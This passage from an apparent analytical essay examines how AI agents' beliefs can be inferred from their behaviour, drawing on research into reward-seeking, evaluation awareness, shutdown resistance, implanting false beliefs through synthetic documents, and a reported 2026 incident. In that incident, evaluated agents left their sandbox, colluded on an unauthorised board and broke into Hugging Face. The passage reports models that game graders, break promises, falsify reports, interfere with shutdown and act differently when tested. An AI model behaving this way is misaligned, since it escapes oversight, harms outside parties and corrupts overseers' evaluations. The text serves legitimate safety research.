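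The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any of the states apart. Cifuentes explains that the goals are about the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The agent can also wander at random until it succeeds, because there is no penalty for taking too long. It only has to get its first move right, which is the bet. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

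Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. Under this weaker assumption, the agent's choices still reveal roughly what it expects each action to lead to. But they don't in general reveal its counterfactual beliefs, even if it bets perfectly. For example, no bet could show whether the robot thinks a faulty signal reverses or sticks. Nayebi also shows that an agent that can't see everything must remember whatever distinguishes situations that call for different bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related case, in which the agent has to work out from its own experience which environment it is in.

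These papers say that an agent "contains" a world model if the model can be calculated from the agent's policy. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorems therefore provide much of the evidence that interpretationists want before attributing beliefs to an agent, but a representationalist would still need evidence from inside the agent.

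The new theorems have one advantage over older results in decision theory, which fit beliefs and utilities to an agent's choices. One can fit beliefs and utilities even to a robot that picks its route at random, so a fit doesn't show that the agent knows anything. The new theorems recover the true probabilities of the environment, so an agent could hardly meet their conditions without learning something about the world.

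However, explaining an agent's behaviour requires knowing the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can also recover these beliefs if the agent performs well *by the standards of its own world model*. This version of the result assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently on it.

### Predicting choices after a change

An observer has usually seen an agent in only a few environments and can't assume that it copes with every change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt calculate what such an observer can predict. They assume that:

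1. The agent behaves as though it had a structural causal model of the world and chose whatever maximizes expected utility in that model. The agent's inner workings may be quite different.
2. The model is correct about training. For every decision the agent could make there, it gives the true probabilities of everything the observer can measure. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent grounded.
3. The observer can measure the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has seen the agent try every decision at least sometimes.
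4. The agent knows what has changed.

In this framework, a belief is any probability that follows from the agent's model. Grounding is a reasonable assumption for an agent that has had plenty of reinforcement learning in the relevant environment. But models that give the same probabilities for the training environment can give different ones for any other situation.

In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients have a particular level of blood pressure, and among them B always works and A works half the time. Doctors now plan to give everyone a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Two models fit the AI's training data equally well but lead it to different choices. In one, B would now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so the AI would prefer B, as one would expect. In the other, B works at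 that blood pressure only for people who would have had it without the second drug, so B would now work for 40% of patients and A for 80%, and the AI would prefer A.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. Suppose someone sets a variable to the value z, and the agent observes c when it decides. The expected utility of a decision in the agent's model then lies between

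lowest = E(Y | c, z) × P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z))

highest = (E(Y | c, z) × P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z))

Here Y is the utility, and the probabilities and averages are those from training under that decision. P(z) is how often the variable had the value z without anyone setting it. It had some other value the remaining 1 − P(z) of the time, and training doesn't show what would have happened in those cases if someone had set it to z. The agent may believe that the utility would have been 0 in all of them, or 1 in all of them.

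The observer can rule a decision out if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other decision. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, the observer can't rule anything out, because for each decision some model that fits the data makes another decision better. A better analysis of the same data wouldn't help. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

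If the agent observes only the variable that someone has set, the formulas become much simpler:

lowest = P(z) × E(Y | z)

highest = P(z) × E(Y | z) + 1 − P(z)

In the medical example, this puts treatment B between 0.4 and 1 and treatment A between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the AI might choose either.

### A worked example: setting the signal by hand

Suppose the signal shows "open" half the time in the delivery robot's training, and when it does, the bridge is open with probability 0.9. These numbers are illustrative and aren't from the paper. If the technician now sets the signal to "open" by hand and tells the robot, the same formulas give a range for the probability the robot will assign to the bridge being open.

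Consider 100 trips. On 50 of them, the signal would have shown "open" anyway, so setting it by hand changes nothing, and the bridge is open on 45. On the other 50, the signal would have shown "closed". The robot has never seen what happens to the bridge when somebody overrides the signal on such trips, so it may believe that the bridge would be open on none of them, on all of them or on any number in between. The total is therefore between 45 and 95, and the probability is between 0.45 and 0.95:

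lowest = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

highest = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95

Each of the following world models fits everything that happened in training.

| What the robot thinks happens when someone overrides a "closed" signal | Probability that the bridge is open | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge keeper suspects tampering and always closes the bridge | 0.45 | Road |
| Nothing, because the signal only reports the state of the bridge | 0.50 | Road |
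| The bridge usually opens, because the signal controls it | 0.90 | Bridge |
| A bridge keeper notices and always opens the bridge | 0.95 | Bridge |

The robot takes the bridge if the probability is above 0.6. Since 0.6 lies inside the range, the observer can't predict the route.

Now suppose that the signal showed "open" on 80% of trips in training, and that the bridge was still open on 90% of those. Of 100 trips, the bridge is open on 72 of the 80 on which the signal would have shown "open" anyway, and only the other 20 are uncertain:

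lowest = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

highest = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92

The whole range is above 0.6, so the robot will take the bridge whichever of these models it has. The observer can predict its choice without knowing whether it thinks the signal controls the bridge.

Prediction becomes easier when the signal usually shows "open" anyway, because the intervention then changes less. With these payoffs, the observer can predict that the agent will take the bridge whenever the signal showed "open" on more than two thirds of training trips, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The observer can never predict that the agent will take the road, because the top of the range is always at least 0.9.

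This calculation assumes that the robot still expects the road to yield 6. If the observer can't be sure of that, then under the full theorem the road could be worth up to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 1. The bridge is worth at least 0.72, so the prediction still holds, by a margin of at least 0.04.

### What makes prediction easier

An observer can predict more if the agent has trained in several environments. Suppose someone will set the signal to "open" and a barrier at the fork to "up" by hand. In ordinary training, these settings occur together on 40 of 100 trips. If the bridge is open on 36 of those, the robot's probability that the bridge will be open after the change could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.96. Now suppose the robot has also trained with the barrier held up by hand, and in that environment the signal shows "open" on 50 of 100 trips. If the bridge is open on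 45 of those, the range narrows to 0.45 to 0.95. If the robot has trained with both set by hand, it has already learned the probability, and the observer can determine it exactly.

Knowing the agent's causal assumptions also helps an observer predict its behaviour. If the robot thinks the signal only reports the state of the bridge, its probability must be 0.5, and an observer who knows this can be certain that it will take the road. If the robot instead thinks that the signal controls the bridge, and that nothing hidden affects both, its probability is 0.9 and it will take the bridge. Bellot and colleagues show that even a partial assumption of this kind narrows the range in the medical example. They use their results to argue for building agents whose world models people can design or inspect.

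The bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, even a strange one in which a bridge keeper closes the bridge whenever someone touches the signal. Real agents may be easier to predict. For instance, Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted language models' decisions about social science from the models' behaviour in other domains. But they changed the topic without intervening on anything the models were reasoning about, so we can't infer from their success how a model would respond to a rewired signal.

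### What makes prediction harder

Sometimes the agent knows something has changed but not how. If the robot hears only that "the signal works differently now", it may think the signal is reversed, broken or perfect. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then cannot rule out any action the agent might take, no matter how much training data there is.

It helps a little if both the agent and the observer know how common each observation is in the new situation. Suppose the medical AI moves to a hospital where 90% of patients have the level of blood pressure that was found in 40% before, for unknown reasons. For a patient with that level, the advantage of treatment B over treatment A could be anywhere from −0.55 to 1, compared with −0.4 to 0.8 when the doctors used a drug to set everyone's blood pressure. (The advantage is the difference in the probability that the treatment works.)

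Real agents also don't meet the assumptions exactly. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues calculated how much the range for B's advantage widens when they relax an assumption:

| Assumption | Range for B's advantage over A |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the intended measure is | −0.64 to 0.82 |
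| Nothing is known about what the AI values | −1 to 1 |

The robot's choice is more robust in the case where the signal showed "open" on 80% of trips. If its beliefs about training are off by up to 0.1, the lowest probability falls from 0.72 to 0.62, which is still high enough for the robot to choose the bridge. If they are off by 0.15, the observer can no longer predict its choice.

Imperfect rationality has a similar effect. Bellot and colleagues assume that an imperfectly rational agent reliably picks the better option only if the difference in expected utility is large enough. In the same case, the bridge is worth at least 7.2 and the road 6, a difference of at least 1.2. If the robot reliably picks the better option only when the difference is more than 2, it might still take the road.

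Not knowing the agent's goals is the most serious of these problems, since an agent's behaviour may fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. The prediction that the robot will take the bridge holds only if the robot values a slow delivery at less than 7.2, on a scale where a fast one is worth 10 and a failed one 0. Arghal and colleagues cite these bounds as limits on what one can infer about goals. But the main theorems assume the agent's utility is known and cover only what it believes and will do, and prediction can only get harder when its goals are unknown.

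### Beliefs about fairness and harm

People may also want to know whether an agent thinks its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if the expected outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. They say an agent "intends" to be fair if this is true in its own world model for every decision and situation. This is a condition on the agent's beliefs, since an agent could meet it without choosing anything for the sake of fairness.

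Suppose a bank's AI lends to applicants from one group, and 70% of them repay. The AI may believe that if the same people had belonged to another group, none of them would have repaid, or that all of them would. The change in repayment rate that it expects from switching groups can therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that an agent thinks a decision is unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, the difference between the worst and best outcomes, so behaviour can't show that the agent thinks the decision is even nearly fair.

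Beliefs about harm are easier to infer. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harming a person if some alternative would have left that person better off. In the medical example's training data, 60% of patients recover with treatment B and 40% with treatment A. An AI that gives everyone B may believe that everyone who would recover with A would also recover with B, so that it harms nobody. Or it may believe that the patients who would recover with A are exactly those who wouldn't recover with B, so that it harms 40% of all patients. The AI's behaviour therefore limits what it can believe about harm, sometimes severely. If 95% of patients recovered with B, it couldn't believe that it was harming more than 5% of them.

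A clinical trial wouldn't narrow this range, because it shows how many patients recover with each treatment but not how the same patient would have done with each. An AI could correctly predict the result of every such trial while holding either view. Its developers would have to ask it or examine its internal activity to find out which view it holds.

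## Experiments that change what an agent believes

Woodward's test was easy to apply to the calculating robot because an engineer could overwrite its stored estimate and see whether it changed route. A language model has no labelled number to overwrite, so researchers who want to change only one of its beliefs have to use less precise methods. They can tell the model something, train the belief into it, or alter its internal states directly.

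### Telling, training and altering

Suppose the company tells the robot by radio that the bridge is closed. If the robot takes the road, it may have believed the message, or it may have taken the message as a hint that the company would prefer the road today. If it carries on to the bridge, it may just not trust the radio. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a study of whether language models do whatever they think an automatic grader will reward. Some models recognised the set-up as a test. One made a choice that looked like loyalty to users, but wrote that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

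The company could instead send the robot on a thousand practice trips with the bridge always closed. The robot would probably take the road afterwards, but it might do so out of habit, without any belief about the bridge. Similarly, a language model trained on stories about AI models that write code in a certain style may copy the style without forming a belief about AI models. Training also produces a new model, whose behaviour is evidence about the old one only if the training changed nothing else that matters.

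An engineer who alters a robot's inner states may pick the wrong one. If the calculating robot also shows its estimate on a screen, changing the number on the screen won't affect its route, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't act on its estimate. Arghal and colleagues might have made this mistake in their grid experiment if they had altered only one layer of the model. Stronger alterations carry the opposite risk because they may disturb much more than the belief being tested.

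### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods by using each to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some claims were about events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were false but conceivable news, or subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

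Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of making a model believe a claim. The first was a prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters so that, for example, the model links baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes a large, varied set of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true. Researchers then train the target model to predict the documents' text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

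They then tested for what they call belief depth. A model that really believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. The belief should also affect its answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and even its rough estimate of what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The model should also keep the belief when challenged. To test this, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

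AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the others alone. The prompted model used its claim in related tasks much as the trained model did, but often abandoned it when challenged. The trained model usually kept its claim, and sometimes argued that its opponent should accept it. Longer reasoning also had almost no effect on implanted beliefs in a test on another model, Qwen3-32B. In one case, the model's reasoning included the fact that 350°F was the common advice, but the model still settled on 450°F.

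Ordinary truth probes classified most of the prompted claims as true, along with most of the trained ones, so they didn't reveal the difference between prompting and training. This supports Friedman and Duede's doubt that a probe can distinguish belief from mere acceptance. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These missed the most plausible trained claims and detected most of the others. But the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can detect. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

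An implanted belief can affect a model's behaviour in some tasks but not others. The model trained on the false claim about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Someone who said only that the model believed the law, or that it didn't, would wrongly predict its behaviour in one of these settings. Experimenters therefore need to choose beliefs that are plausible to the model and check that it uses them in the kind of task they care about. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, so their results may not carry over to beliefs about values or to large systems of connected beliefs.

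### What the grader wants

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave differently only if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

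Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards without representing a grader doesn't count. The definition applies whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

They chose synthetic documents over prompts because the beliefs they wanted to teach were false and often odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. At first they taught each model one such belief at a time, and this failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that only wants to serve its users might follow the grader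 because it assumes that users want the same thing.

So they taught two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of a model reads documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy reads documents in which these preferences are swapped. The measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

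where R is the share of programs in which the model uses comprehensions. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the users, and zero if it ignores both or gives them equal weight. It therefore shows which of the two has more influence, and not how much influence each has.

When a model already uses a style nearly always or hardly ever, the rate at which it uses that style has little room to change. Højmark and colleagues therefore replaced each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), for most comparisons. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% are both increases of about 1.

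They used three choices of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting the program stop. They wrote documents about the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and expected the last two to matter least. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, with the same total length as the other side's and a similar structure and tone. The documents described only what each party preferred, never what AI models did, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

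#### Checking the method on known cases

Before testing o3, they checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

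But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version rather than to the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new loyalty less firmly than the other two. It still leaned more towards users than the original model had. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. It seems safer to rely on how the gap changes between versions of a model than on whether it is positive or negative.

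#### Later versions sided more with the grader

They then tested four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of a pair of parties, a coding style and a direction of conflict, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

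On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader conflicted with. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. These conflicts serve as a control, because if later checkpoints had just become better at acting on whatever they read about people's preferences, those gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets, and the researchers don't know why.

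Quotation marks are harmless, so they repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by using a tool it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition. The last column converts the difference to log-odds.

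| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Nearly all the difference between the two copies came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies largely avoids this problem, since both read about honesty. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave the same pattern.

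In one attempt, the late checkpoint's written reasoning shows the belief. The model recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that its grader would run tests on the code, and decided to break its promise. Højmark and colleagues say they picked this example because it is striking. In separate tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed some of the behaviour.

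They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by changing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour, measured on comprehensions, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood already had the independent impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more thoroughly. The documents didn't mention the tricks either model had learned, so both models seem to have acquired a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

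#### What else could explain the increase

A later checkpoint might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the results. We would also expect an increase if pleasing the grader works across many training tasks. But the study covered one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the results may not apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

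The researchers trained each copy only once per setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. They didn't check broadly whether the training had changed the models in unrelated ways. In complicated tasks, models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be reward-seeking, or it might not have thought of the grader's preferences.

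### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Language models often recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do. The belief "I am being tested" therefore matters especially to anyone who uses tests to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested is a poor way to measure this belief because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question may suggest the idea to the model.

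*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests at OpenAI and in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

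Hsu and Arnesen then changed the agents' beliefs by telling them about the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose made them substantially worse. So it would have been wrong to explain an agent's behavior by its knowing that it was in a test, and better to explain it by what it thought the test was for. However, some of the improvement may come from following an instruction, because telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to asking it to respect them.

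*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The large drop for Fable 5.2 does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation changes little, because the sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, which is the kind of information that mattered in their experiment.

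peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of a larger set of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with a flaw it could exploit. It had also misreported the numbers in its own code, so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders of raising false alarms. Good behaviour in obvious traps was therefore a poor guide to how honest the model was elsewhere.

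#### Weakening the belief from inside

Developers can also use activation steering to try to make a model less likely to think it is being tested. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the idea of being tested, then push the activity the opposite way while the model works. A post by Hua on the AI Alignment Forum describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The model had become more aware of tests in the later stages of its training. Steering made it mention being tested less often and sometimes made its responses more misaligned.

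Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well partly because it thought it was in a test, but there is another possible explanation for the results. One of the internal features that Anthropic linked to tests stood for AI safety in general. Pushing against such a feature might make a model think less about safety as well as tests, and either change could worsen its responses.

A model with known habits provides a cleaner check. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering made the model write code during tests as it would in real use. The researchers had derived the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so the direction couldn't simply have encoded the new habit.

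Anthropic has also used steering on beliefs about graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that steering against the model's representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, so the model was apparently using that representation to earn reward.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports how often awareness of a test seems to matter in the company's newest models. In a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos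 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what the model did, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse. The objection is sound. A judge who finds the idea of a test active just before a choice has found a possible cause, in the way that an observer might notice an estimate on the wired robot's screen just before it turns. To learn whether the model would have chosen differently, one has to weaken the idea and run the conversation again.

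### When a clearer instruction changes the explanation

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't want. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

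Some later experiments do better on these points, though not necessarily in response to the criticism. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking before measuring it, test their method on models whose loyalties they know, and rely on rates over hundreds of attempts. They also label their sample transcripts as cherry-picked. Seeing human traits too readily is harder to avoid, because an intuitive explanation may fit the behaviour well until someone tests one more condition.

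In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some of the models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. This can look like self-preservation, because a person who did something similar might be trying to stay alive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for a more ordinary explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in an earlier version of the experiment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The prompt had asked it both to do the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and the model had put the tasks first. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

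Suppose a dispatcher tells the delivery robot to deliver a parcel, and also to stop if the depot calls. The depot calls and the robot drives on. It may want to keep running, or it may believe that the delivery takes priority over the call. The dispatcher then explains that calls from the depot take priority and sends the robot out again. If the robot stops this time when the depot calls, a mistaken belief about priority explains what it did on both trips. A desire to keep running explains both trips only if we also assume that the robot wants even more to obey a clear order.

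That extra assumption isn't absurd, so the clarification doesn't settle everything. A model might work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing and treat this as a reason to prevent one, but give more weight to an explicit order. The clarified order would then outweigh that reason without removing it. The original instructions may also not have been very ambiguous, since a pupil who has to hand in an exam when the bell rings doesn't usually think unfinished questions justify disabling the bell.

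Schlatter and colleagues also found that the models' behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, which fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation. But the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user. This fits the explanation less well, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. If the models had only been unsure what took priority, one would have expected the opposite result.

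None of these explanations requires a model to value its own survival for its own sake. To test whether it does, an experimenter could adapt the guaranteed-outcome test that Ward and colleagues use for intentions, by convincing the model that another agent will finish the task if the model is shut down. A model that interfered only to get the task done should then stop interfering, even without a clearer instruction about priorities. If it continued, self-preservation would be a more plausible explanation.

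## The dispute over why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to. People have since argued about why they did it, and about whether it makes sense to say they wanted or believed anything.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. After spending six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, they attributed the attack to the agents' goal of getting a passing score and their false belief that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers.

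### The belief about the grader

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof of success. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

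Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, the agents could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would review the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool one. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the supposed grader worked.

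Dennett's rule was to attribute a false belief only with an explanation of how it arose, and there is a good one here. Besides the paper, the task instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any flaw other than the one named.

The belief also helps explain some otherwise odd behaviour. Agents that had seen the flag for their own task called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to notice, and some agents warned newcomers not to look. When the group needed a volunteer for an experiment that might ruin the volunteer's run, recruiters argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. Agents that thought only the flag mattered would have had no reason to do any of this.

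The transcripts count against a simpler explanation based on a different false belief, that the attack was allowed. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents wrote quite openly in their reasoning about trying to disguise their actions, although a grader with the full record could have read that reasoning too. This fits the investigators' explanation less well. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have left the agents unconcerned about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Perhaps the agents believed only that the grader would look at what they did. Or perhaps they applied a broader belief in some parts of their work and not in others, like the model that used a false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected it when asked to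 criticise it.

### What the count of motives is worth

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
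| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the grader and about 30 mainly by solutions or records. The two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want a record of someone else's attempt in order to see how the grader had responded to it.

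OpenAI favours the second motive, and its report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. One could test which motive an agent had by convincing it that its task had no solution. An agent that wanted a solution should then lose interest in Hugging Face, while one that was after the grader should carry on. Wijk and colleagues think the grader mattered more because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The false belief still matters if the agents wanted solutions, though, because an agent that already had the flag needed a proper solution only if it thought the flag wouldn't be enough.

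The numbers in the table are less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They couldn't read all of this in six days, so they left most of the sorting to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and they had no time to check the labels for the 100 agents in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

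They also noticed that the analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. This is a serious problem for a study of motives, because such an analyst will tend to report the reason the agent gave as the reason it acted. Davidson's point about the umbrella was that the two can differ.

The 100 agents are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they joined within the same hour, on a board where others had been discussing the grader for days. If a few influential agents cared about the grader and the rest picked up the topic from them, nearly all the transcripts would still mention it. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The figure of 97 therefore measures how common the thought was, but not how many agents would not have joined without it.

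### If the agents had learned the truth

The philosopher Raphaël Millière has pointed out that this explanation implies the agents would have stopped if they had learned the truth about the grader. This counterfactual is List's first condition for a belief to explain an action.

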